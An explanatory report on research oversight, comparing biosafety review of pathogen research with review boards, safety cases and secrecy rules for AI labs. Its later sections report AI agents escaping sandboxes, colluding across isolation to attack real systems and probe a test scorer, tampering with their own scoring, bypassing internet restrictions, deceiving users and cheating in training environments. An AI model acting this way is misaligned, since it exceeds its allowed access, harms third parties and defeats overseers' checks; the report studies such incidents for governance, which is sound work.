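The American Society for Microbiology objects that the categories are too broad. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society warned that shutting down research in these categories would weaken the country's response to infectious disease. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather see the government invest in safe facilities and training. The categories could cover, for example, a laboratory that tests whether a flu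 strain can evade a vaccine. The laboratory may produce an evasive strain, one of the seven outcomes, even though its aim is a better vaccine. The policy doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, and a footnote directs reviewers to weigh such benefits, so the study might be allowed, but the researcher would have to apply to find out.

The new standard seems unclear. The old lists didn't cover every pathogen, but a researcher could check whether hers was listed. Now she must decide, without a number for either, whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood" or is merely possible and highly unlikely, and whether a risk is "substantial". The policy's glossary adds to the confusion by stating that a risk mitigation plan is not a plan for carrying out potential dangerous gain-of-function research, even though only that research requires a risk mitigation plan. RAND's *A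 Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria, which could help experts and AI systems reach consistent decisions. Without criteria of this kind, the complaints of 2024 will probably return.

### Whether oversight has prevented harm

There are few public figures on what earlier reviews achieved. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said in 2017 that the 2014 pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH later allowed ten of them to continue. Under the framework that followed, the department-level committee reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, including bird flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose experiments had started the controversy. The committee's approval of their work became widely known only when the journal *Science* reported it in 2019.

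GAO's audit helps explain why outsiders know so little. HHS tells other federal bodies how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens and what it did about the risks, but it doesn't report this more widely. The auditors found that HHS agencies generally identify the risks of a proposed experiment, judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and can refuse funding if they are not. This is evidence that the agencies have sensible procedures before they award a grant, but it doesn't show how often those procedures changed an experiment or how well researchers kept to their safeguards afterwards.

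In 2023 GAO asked HHS to develop standard terms for identifying proposals that needed department-level review, and to publish more about who reviewed them and how. HHS had done neither by December 2025. GAO had also repeated an older recommendation, still open, that a single body assess the combined risk from the country's high-containment laboratories, including private ones. The agencies' overall record was better. They had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations on pathogen research that GAO made over a decade.

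A small number of reviews may mean that dangerous proposals are rare, that agencies fail to recognise and refer them, or that some scientists drop risky ideas once they learn a committee will examine them. In the last case the rule has worked, but there is no rejected proposal to count. Compliance in the laboratory is also hard to measure. Gillum and colleagues cite studies in which prominent investigators often resisted safety requirements, and in which everyday habits and hierarchies determined whether people followed a rule in substance or only on paper. An audit of written procedures would miss most of this.

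Counting disasters doesn't help much either, because they are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each risky project has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a serious outbreak, and that good oversight halves it. For 20 projects over ten years, the chance of no outbreak is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, without oversight and 0.9995²⁰⁰, or 90%, with it. Ten quiet years are likely in both cases, so they are almost no evidence of whether the oversight works. Yet halving the risk could be extremely valuable if an outbreak might kill millions.

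A better test of oversight would look at reviewers' decisions. Reviewers could publish how many proposals they changed and why, with the hazardous details removed, and someone could give several committees the same proposal to see whether they agree. The annual reports required by the 2026 policy could supply some of the evidence about changed proposals, but the policy doesn't require any comparison between committees.

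### Mirror organisms

Some biologists have stopped dangerous work before any rule required it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and living things almost always use the same one. They build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both.

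Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check also depend on shape. A mirror bacterium, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria, might therefore escape many of these defences and spread through people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one, and "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", a 2024 paper in Science, estimated that doing so would take at least a decade. Several of its authors, including Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells but gave up that goal after studying the risks.

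The 2026 policy covers mirror organisms in a footnote, as an example of making a biological agent more harmful. Wain-Hobson considers this consistent with what many signers of the warning wanted. The researchers identified the hazard and gave up the work, and the government banned funding for it about a year and a half later.

Several things made restraint easier for the signers than it would be for most people. Very few laboratories could attempt a mirror cell, so few others could replace a scientist who withdrew. There was no product to sell, and the signers could continue related work, such as making single mirror molecules for use as drugs. The hazard was also specific enough to name. Even so, whether the warning worked will remain uncertain for years, because a laboratory that ignored it would probably not have succeeded yet.

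### What the pathogen laws cost

The best-known study of costs examines an older kind of control, which restricts access to the pathogens themselves. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by mail, which was legal. Congress responded with a law that required laboratories to register before sending or receiving listed pathogens, known as select agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, two more laws regulated their possession and use. These laws barred certain people from the work, including anyone convicted of a serious crime, and required security checks on the rest. By the end of 2012, according to Morse, the system covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people.

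Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, searched the scientific literature for signs that the two laws had harmed research. They counted papers and authors on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, and traced who had written with whom. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often causes infections in hospitals but is not a select agent. If a change appeared in all three fields, the laws were unlikely to be its main cause.

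Several of the expected harms didn't appear. The number of papers grew, new authors entered the field, and research did not become concentrated in a few privileged institutions. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax when the work didn't require possessing live, virulent bacteria. Elizabeth Casman, one of the study's authors, told a reporter that the laws had inhibited international collaboration, which was only part of what her team had found.

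The striking result was in the number of papers published per million dollars of research funding. Morse's review reports the figures below. The last column divides each fall in that number by the fall for *Klebsiella*.

| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall, as a factor | Fall relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

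Each paper on anthrax therefore cost more than five times as much as before. The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose, by about half. The select agent laws don't cover that bacterium, so they can't have caused the rise, and whatever did probably affected the other fields too. After an adjustment for this, anthrax papers cost 3.7 times as much as before and Ebola papers 1.5 times as much.

Researchers were sure that the rules slowed their work. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Casman reported that scientists had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same room, and that some had spent research money on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, recalled that in 1998 she waited about a month for clearance to enter the highest-security area. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months to begin training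 at the level below. Some of the delay came from Army requirements that went beyond the law.

But funding rose sharply in the same years, which could lower the number of papers per dollar without any new rules. If a field's annual funding rises from $10 million to $100 million while its output rises from 170 papers to 300, its output per million dollars falls from 17 papers to 3. New money often goes first into buildings and training, or into developing vaccines, which yields fewer publications. Papers also appear years after the grants that pay for them.

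The comparison with *Klebsiella* removes trends that affected all of microbiology, but it can't separate the effect of the new rules from that of the surge of money for biodefence, because *Klebsiella* research had neither. Morse concludes that the regulations alone can't account for the higher cost. The gap between anthrax and Ebola supports him to some extent, since both were subject to the same laws and yet the cost of anthrax papers rose far more. Anthrax was an obvious place to spend money after the letters of 2001. Alternatively, Ebola laboratories may already have had such strict security that the laws added less. A field that received only the money or only the rules would be a better comparison.

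Dias and colleagues also found that authors left select agent research at a higher rate than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Funding may again be part of the reason, because a rush of money attracts people who publish once or twice and return to their old subjects. But if the paperwork was driving out experienced scientists, the laws did harm that papers per dollar does not measure, since people who have handled a dangerous pathogen for years are probably less likely to let it escape.

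## Review boards for AI research

AI research has no equivalent of the federal review that American biologists face before working on dangerous pathogens. The labs mostly decide for themselves which experiments to run. But Stanford has tied some research grants to a review of possible harm to society, and in 2026 the labs began to add formal checks before their riskiest training.

### What a board would review

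A board could review a project before it starts, while it is under way, or just before its results are released. From a proposal, reviewers learn what the researchers hope to find out, which model they will use and what they will let it do. During the experiment, reviewers can see what the model has become able to do, and stop the work if it becomes more capable than anyone expected. At release, the model already exists, so they can only decide who else may use it.

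The labs' safety policies have focused on release. The risk assessments in OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has released and in some cases to models it uses internally. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. A board that enforced only rules like these would rarely review a model that researchers had made dangerous for an experiment, because the lab would have no plans to release it.

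Blocking a release doesn't stop the research. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had been more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without the user's permission. But the company hoped to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A research board would have had to decide whether to allow that training, even after a deployment board had refused the release and finished its job.

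### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Universities already have institutional review boards, which approve experiments on people and protect the participants. Under federal guidance, these boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", and many decline to review AI projects that involve no human subjects.

Stanford professors set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year. The board worked with a university institute that funds AI research, and the institute released no money until the review was complete.

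1. Applicants attached a statement to their grant proposal, usually of about a page. They described the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explained how they would reduce them.
2. The institute judged scientific merit and sent the board only the proposals it wanted to fund.
3. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They rated their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments.
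4. The panel met to discuss the most worrying proposals, then decided which could go ahead and which needed a reply from the applicants.
5. The panel's chairs worked with those applicants, by email or in meetings, until they had an acceptable plan.
6. The board made its recommendation, and the institute took the final decision.

Early applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the board required them to say what they would do about the risk. As a result, applicants can't fill the statement with reassurance as easily as the self-graded x-risk sheet.

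The board reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a reply on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panelists raised a risk that the applicants hadn't mentioned.

In a survey answered by lead researchers from 23 of the small projects, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those who hadn't been through revisions would do so only if the funder required it. The interviews gave weaker evidence of influence. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name something concrete they had changed, and one of the four had rethought the main research question. Another researcher said the panel's comments might have changed the project, but they concerned data the team had already collected.

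These results probably overstate how well the review worked. A third of the lead researchers didn't answer the survey, some applicants had chosen the grant programme because it included an ethics review, and nobody had measured attitudes beforehand. The board also dealt mostly with harms such as bias and loss of privacy, which researchers can often reduce by changing the design. It was less effective against deliberate misuse. On one proposal to analyse satellite images, the panelists pointed out that naming the danger of surveillance does nothing to prevent it, but they let the project proceed without asking for a reply.

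The board approved all 41 proposals, so its record doesn't show whether it would stop a dangerous one. At least one panelist wanted to veto several projects. Most of the researchers surveyed thought the board should be able to reject a proposal, while some engineers worried that vague fears would keep people from studying important questions. A medical researcher raised a better objection. An institutional review board gets into serious trouble if it approves experiments that turn out to be harmful, but this board faced no such consequence, so it was unclear how much authority it deserved.

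The founders of the Ethics and Society Review planned to extend it to fields such as bioengineering and elections. In June 2023, a Stanford Daily article on ethics centres trying to cover research that the older boards leave out described the review. An undated statement form from the board lists four chairs, all among the founders who wrote the 2021 paper. The public record since then is too sparse to show whether the board ever refused a project or how active it is now.

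### Who reviews research at the labs

OpenAI's main internal reviewers are the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. Under the Preparedness Framework, they recommend safeguards for highly capable models. Management can accept or reject the advice, so the group cannot stop a research project on its own. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees management's decision. In November 2026, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. The company said its decisions "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear how often the group sees them.

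OpenAI proposed a stronger check in September. The company believes labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. The proposal builds on the safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written safety cases in industries where failures kill people. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies the idea earlier, before a model is ready for use.

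卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure for reviewing a training run. The team responsible for the run writes a case for it, explaining how the team trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Auditors and the board's safety committee get access to the case.

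This is the closest thing to a research review board that a frontier lab has publicly described, but OpenAI was still introducing it in September and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A lab could therefore follow them without reviewing other kinds of experiment. Zvi wasn't sure the plan would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carried it out in full.

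Anthropic has described a narrower kind of review, which covers the reinforcement learning environments used to train its models. Each environment consists of a task and a way of scoring it, and a badly made one rewards the model for cheating. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. The reviewers can keep a task out of a training run, but Anthropic has not said that they can stop the research project behind it.

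Labs have also begun to make room for outside evaluators. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators from other organisations within the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Neither pledge is known to include a veto. An evaluator who can warn the public still has some influence over a lab, but the lab controls what she sees and may control what she can publish. This control can matter a great deal, as shown by Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment in October.

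| Reviewers | What they review | Can they stop a research project? | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Grant proposals | They can advise against funding | The university; the funder decides |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards for highly capable models | No, they make recommendations | OpenAI's management |
| OpenAI's safety-case reviewers | Frontier reinforcement learning runs | Yes, each has a veto | OpenAI, with access for a board committee |
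| Anthropic's environment reviewers | Tasks used in training | Only the use of a particular task | Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators | A lab's work from the inside | No known power to do so | Their own organisation; the lab grants access |

### Dangerous models built for study

A review board's hardest decision is whether to let a safety researcher make a model dangerous on purpose, because the danger is what the researcher wants to study. In 2025, OpenAI made a dangerous version of gpt-oss before releasing it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. Developers had usually tested whether the released version of such a model refused harmful requests. But an attacker can retrain the model, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous an altered version could become.

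OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing requests and used OpenAI's most effective methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared the retrained versions with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both subjects.

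The altered model refused almost nothing. It did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, but worse on the others and in hacking. It was generally the most capable open model in biology, but on most tests some existing open model came close to the ordinary version of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase what attackers could do in biology, without substantially advancing the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

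The comparison probably overstated the risk of gpt-oss relative to other open models, since the team had not retrained those models for harm as well. OpenAI did not release the altered weights and published only an outline of its methods.

A life-science committee would recognise most of the questions this study raises.

| Question from biology | Answer for OpenAI's study | What changes for AI |
|---|---|---|
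| Does the project aim for a more harmful result? | Yes, by design | Little |
| Would a safer substitute do? | Partly. Most of the biology tests used harmless tasks, but only gpt-oss could show what gpt-oss might become | A smaller model may lack the ability in question |
| What good will the results do? | They helped OpenAI decide whether to release the model | The decision may be months away instead of years |
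| How will the team contain it? | OpenAI did not release the altered weights | Theft and copying matter more than accidental infection |
| When must the work stop? | When further training would not change the decision | A test score has to take the place of signs of disease |

The last question needs the most thought because a worst-case study is meant to measure how far risk can rise, whereas a biologist has to stop if her work turns out to be riskier than she expected. A board could tie the stopping point to the decision the study is meant to inform. If a lab would refuse to release any model that could reach High after retraining, the team can stop as soon as its altered version clearly reaches High, since more training would make the model more dangerous without changing the decision. This rule would not have cut OpenAI's study short, because the model stayed below High.

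The case for the study also depends on the release of the original model. Once gpt-oss was public, anyone with enough money and skill could repeat the experiment, so OpenAI's altered copy added little long-term danger. A lab that does the same to a model it keeps private may be creating the most dangerous system in existence, one that nobody else could make without stealing the original model. A board should require much better containment in that case.

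Conflicts of interest also differ in AI research. In biology, reviewers worry that a scientist who wants a striking result will go too far. OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so a reviewer would also have to ask whether the team had tried hard enough to make the model dangerous. SecureBio, a nonprofit, helped run additional tests and found that the altered model performed about as well as o3 on average. Those tests were a useful check on the scores, but an independent board could have asked for a second team to attempt the retraining.

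Anthropic researchers suspected that models that learn to cheat in training become more willing to do harm elsewhere. In 2026, they deliberately trained one of the company's larger models on 80 real environments where it could cheat. In later tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own scoring. The same model without this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

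Another AI model simulated the response to every action in those tests, so nothing the dangerous model did reached a real computer. This precaution resembles a biologist's use of a weakened strain, so a board could reasonably approve the tests more quickly. The board would still need to ask about the model's weights, which would be dangerous if someone connected them to real tools.

### Tests that reached real systems

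The reviewers' questions about containment were hypothetical until July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August report found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

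OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three incidents in an outside contractor's test environment. The incidents might have stayed unknown without that search, since two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

After the damage, both companies themselves decided to stop part of their work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in its research clusters, the company immediately halted frontier-model jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations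 of unreleased models, its own evaluations for a shorter time, and its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that both rivals had now paused work over safety.

A board that had read the plans beforehand could probably have caught much of what went wrong in Anthropic's tests. The company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and that configuration was wrong. The model was told that it had no internet access when it did. In one case the invented target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, state clearly what the model may not touch, and watch the run as it happens. An attentive reviewer could check most of these in an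 afternoon. Such a list is easier to write after an accident, but safety engineers ordinarily ask what happens if a setting is wrong.

The OpenAI incident would have been harder to prevent, because the agents escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. A reviewer could still have asked what would happen if the sandbox failed. The answer would have been worrying, since OpenAI did not yet monitor every training and test run in which models used tools. The UK AI Security Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so a board could have required the institute to show that someone could stop the model in time.

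Reviewers would have had more trouble predicting how the models would behave. Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had given no sign of misalignment this severe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar experience with a model designed to work for long periods. Employees who used the model encountered failures that earlier tests had missed, and the company suspended access while it built new tests. A board that trusted the original audits and tests would have approved both models with too much confidence. It would do better to assume that the model may try to escape, and to judge the plan by what would happen if it did.

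The new controls also had gaps. In September, another OpenAI agent working on a training task got past the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models.

### Obstacles inside a lab

The people who can veto OpenAI's training runs are its own executives, and a delay costs the company money. Some of them also lead the research under review. The best remedy is to make a bad approval easy for others to discover. If a dissent is written down, auditors and the board's committee can compare it with the final decision. OpenAI also plans to make safety part of the performance review of the senior leader in charge of a run. Stanford had a milder version of this problem because its panelists were judging colleagues. It kept the first round of comments anonymous and let the chairs handle disagreements. A lab could go further by giving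 a vote to someone it doesn't employ and can't easily dismiss.

Time is a bigger practical difficulty. An AI experiment may take a few hours, while the new federal body for biology can take 90 days to review a single file. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were creating training environments faster than the company could vet them. Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which let flawed environments stay in use.

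A board can approve a standard procedure once, let researchers work within it, and read only the proposals that fall outside it. If a lab runs 400 safety experiments a month and its board can read 20 proposals, the board can keep up as long as at least 95% of the experiments fit an approved procedure. If only 90% fit, the backlog grows by 20 a month. Bernstein and colleagues thought that having staff sort proposals first could halve the number their faculty panel had to read. This system would need random checks to keep researchers from stretching the approved procedures to cover unusual work.

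Automatic monitoring can then deal with what happens during a run. When OpenAI's system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is fast enough for AI research, but OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models being monitored.

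A review board has to act before training starts because it can't recall copies of a model's weights. A laboratory can destroy its stock of a virus and have some confidence that the virus is gone, but a stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original, and the owner may not know that anyone has taken it. The board can decide where the team will store the weights, who may run them and when the team must delete them. It has less control over ideas, because a researcher who has learned how to make a model more dangerous can repeat the work elsewhere. Whether she may publish it is a matter for a separate review.

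The biologists' system also depends on public money, but frontier labs pay for their own research. Public funders of AI research haven't used their power very well in any case. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), their application forms mostly emphasise benefits to society, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms.

A lab could use computing power the way Stanford used grant money, by refusing to start a risky job until the board had approved it. Researchers can't train a large model without time on the company's machines. Bernstein and colleagues made a similar suggestion, that companies might tie reviews to other resources, such as new positions. OpenAI showed in August that it can hold back individual jobs, when it made them wait until they met a new security standard. It moved safety and alignment work to the secured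 systems first. That order is sensible for a board too, provided projects labeled "safety" still have to meet the standard.

This arrangement is weak because whoever controls the computers can overrule the board. Only a law or a binding agreement between companies would prevent that. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. According to Zvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards before a model passes a fixed level of capability, but did not say who would enforce the limits.

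A legal requirement would need a clear trigger. OpenAI prefers to base the levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. They would also miss much of what makes a model built for study dangerous. Training a model to stop refusing can leave its general ability almost unchanged, so a board that relied on perplexity could miss the project. A better rule for safety research would require registration of any experiment that removes safeguards or deliberately trains harmful behaviour.

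## Secrecy and need-to-know rules

A need-to-know rule lets an experiment go ahead but limits who learns the result, whereas a review board can stop the experiment before it starts. Suppose a safety researcher at a frontier lab finds a way to train models with a fifth less computing power. If she publishes the method, every lab can use it. If she tells only the colleagues who need it, her lab can train a stronger model on the same machines while its rivals gain nothing. If she had never done the work, no lab would have the method until someone else found it.

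How much danger secrecy avoids therefore depends on who keeps the secret. A small institute that trains no large models can't exploit such a method, so its silence keeps the finding from advancing anyone's capabilities. If the leading lab keeps the method secret, it still uses it to improve the world's strongest model, and the secrecy slows only its competitors. Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* describes this second kind of secrecy. The company generally doesn't publish capabilities research, because it doesn't want to speed up the field, but it uses that research to improve the models its safety staff study.

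### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Berkeley nonprofit that worked on alignment long before today's frontier labs existed. In 2018 it decided to keep most new results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares (2018), then its executive director, and colleagues explained the reasons in a post.

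MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about ideas such as optimisation, so that later engineers could think precisely about how to direct a powerful AI. Soares couldn't predict whether success would also help capabilities researchers. Interval arithmetic calculates upper and lower bounds for each answer, so users know how large the error can be, but it doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's ideas were like that, it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it when they developed machine learning. If MIRI's ideas were more like probability theory, publishing them might hasten dangerous AI, and the connection might take years to appear. Soares therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

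Soares also argued that secrecy helps people think. A researcher who expects to publish has to ask whether each new idea could help someone build dangerous AI. Soares reported that he and his colleagues flinched from ideas they hadn't yet checked, which might include most of the deep ideas they were looking for. When MIRI set up rooms and retreats where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside, people said they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely. Under the new policy, they could tell a colleague about an idea first and consider the risks of sharing it more widely later.

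The evidence for this is the researchers' own impressions. Secrecy also meant they did not have to wonder how their work would look to outsiders, which Soares counted as a separate and smaller benefit, so it is hard to know which effect made the difference. The argument is also weaker at a frontier lab, where the colleagues a researcher can talk to freely include the people who will train the next model.

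Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. People elsewhere would be unable to build on its results, and the longer MIRI waited to publish, the more likely someone was to duplicate the work. He still expected research to go faster overall under the policy. By the end of 2020, MIRI had concluded that the research directions it announced with the policy had largely failed. Few outsiders had seen enough of the work to help correct it, but the failure doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake, because ambitious research often fails in the open too.

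### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, a London company that began work on alignment in 2022, wrote much more detailed rules. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* applies to information that could speed up the arrival of AGI. The policy covers code and techniques for training networks faster. It also covers Conjecture's interest in such a technique, even a published one, because revealing that interest could draw attention to the technique.

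| Level | Who may know | What it takes to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, inside or outside the company | Every member of the project and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as the staff of two organisations | Every member agrees to publish, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | – |

Conjecture justified the limits with arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. For a team of five, it is 77%. The calculation assumes that each person's discretion is independent of everyone else's, but it explains why the company didn't share every secret with all its staff.

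A project goes through the following steps.

1. The project's leader meets the "infohazard coordinator", who at Conjecture was its chief executive, Connor Leahy. They discuss what the project covers and who already knows about it, then choose a level. Any project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts as secret. Anyone may ask for a project to be secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse.
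2. The team keeps a document that lists everyone with access, along with any facts that members may share more widely.
3. To add someone to a secret project, a member first asks the leader and then tells the rest of the team. If anyone objects, the coordinator decides. If nobody objects, the coordinator can still veto the addition.
4. To change the level, members follow the rules in the table. They can also make a private or public project secret if the coordinator agrees, though Conjecture warned that withdrawing public information tends to attract attention to it.

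Anyone, including a senior manager, who leaks a secret on purpose loses their job. The coordinator judges whether a leak was deliberate. Staff who make honest mistakes can expect leniency, which encourages them to report leaks quickly. If someone asks directly, employees are supposed to admit that they are following a secrecy policy and explain why.

It is much easier to close a project under these rules than to open one. If each of ten members has a 90% chance of agreeing to publish, the chance that all ten agree is 35%, and the outsiders still have to approve. That balance may be right for a faster training method, but a harmless safety result from a secret project needs the same approvals before it can be published. Conjecture restricts whole projects because staff can keep track of a few secrets more easily than a hundred, and it accepts that this hides more than necessary.

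The outside advisers are the best part of the design because everyone else in the process works with Conjecture and may share its view of what is dangerous. When Conjecture posted the policy, however, it was still asking people to serve as advisers. Its suggestions included Paul Christiano and John Wentworth.

### Anthropic's review, and which rules survive

Anthropic sorts its research into three types: capabilities research, which it generally doesn't publish; "alignment capabilities," which covers new training methods such as RLHF; and "alignment science," which studies how well those methods work. An Anthropic researcher said in 2023 that the company treats no subject as automatically safe to publish. It weighs each release's expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases through a formal review. He thought it would be irresponsible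 to describe in detail what the company considers safe, so outsiders can't tell exactly what it would withhold.

A case from the same year shows that a paper's subject is a poor guide to whether it is safe to publish. Researchers at Stanford designed Hyena, a type of neural network meant to handle long texts with much less computing than the standard design, and credited interpretability research, including Anthropic's, with making their work possible. A rule that all interpretability research is safe to publish would not have accounted for this connection, and a reviewer reading the interpretability papers one by one might well have missed it too.

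It is unclear how many of these rules still apply in 2026. MIRI has turned mainly to policy and public communication, so its rule covers less research, if it is still in force. Conjecture planned to revise its policy every quarter, so the published text may be long out of date. Anthropic shows the clearest sign of continuing, having cited the risk of speeding up other developers as one reason for its redactions to METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

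### People as the main leak

Labs have put much of their security effort into protecting model weights, which they can keep on a few guarded servers, but they can't confine ideas in the same way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, examines how a company might protect the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. The researchers consulted 20 experts on security and AI, and listed 44 ways someone could obtain such an idea, from bribing employees to reading screens over their shoulders.

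The experts consistently gave the highest priority to people. An engineer may unintentionally reveal a technique in a conference talk or at a party, and no software can prevent that. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the easiest to pass on, because they can be explained in a few sentences. The same idea may exist in code, in a design document and in the memories of everyone who worked on it, and each copy needs protection. These are expert judgements, and nobody has counted actual leaks, which would be hard because a lab may never learn how a rival got an idea.

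Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge into compartments, so that one careless or dishonest person can't reveal everything. Their example is an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how the data affect another team's secret training recipe. The answer she gets changes as security rises through five levels. With no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

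| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | She reads the full recipe in a store that is open to all staff |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who gives her a summary |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A member of the other team writes a summary that omits the method, and a monitoring system logs the transfer |
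| 4 | State hackers in their ordinary operations | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify her if it leaked |
| 5 | States making a top-priority effort | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, and officers carry the summary between isolated buildings |

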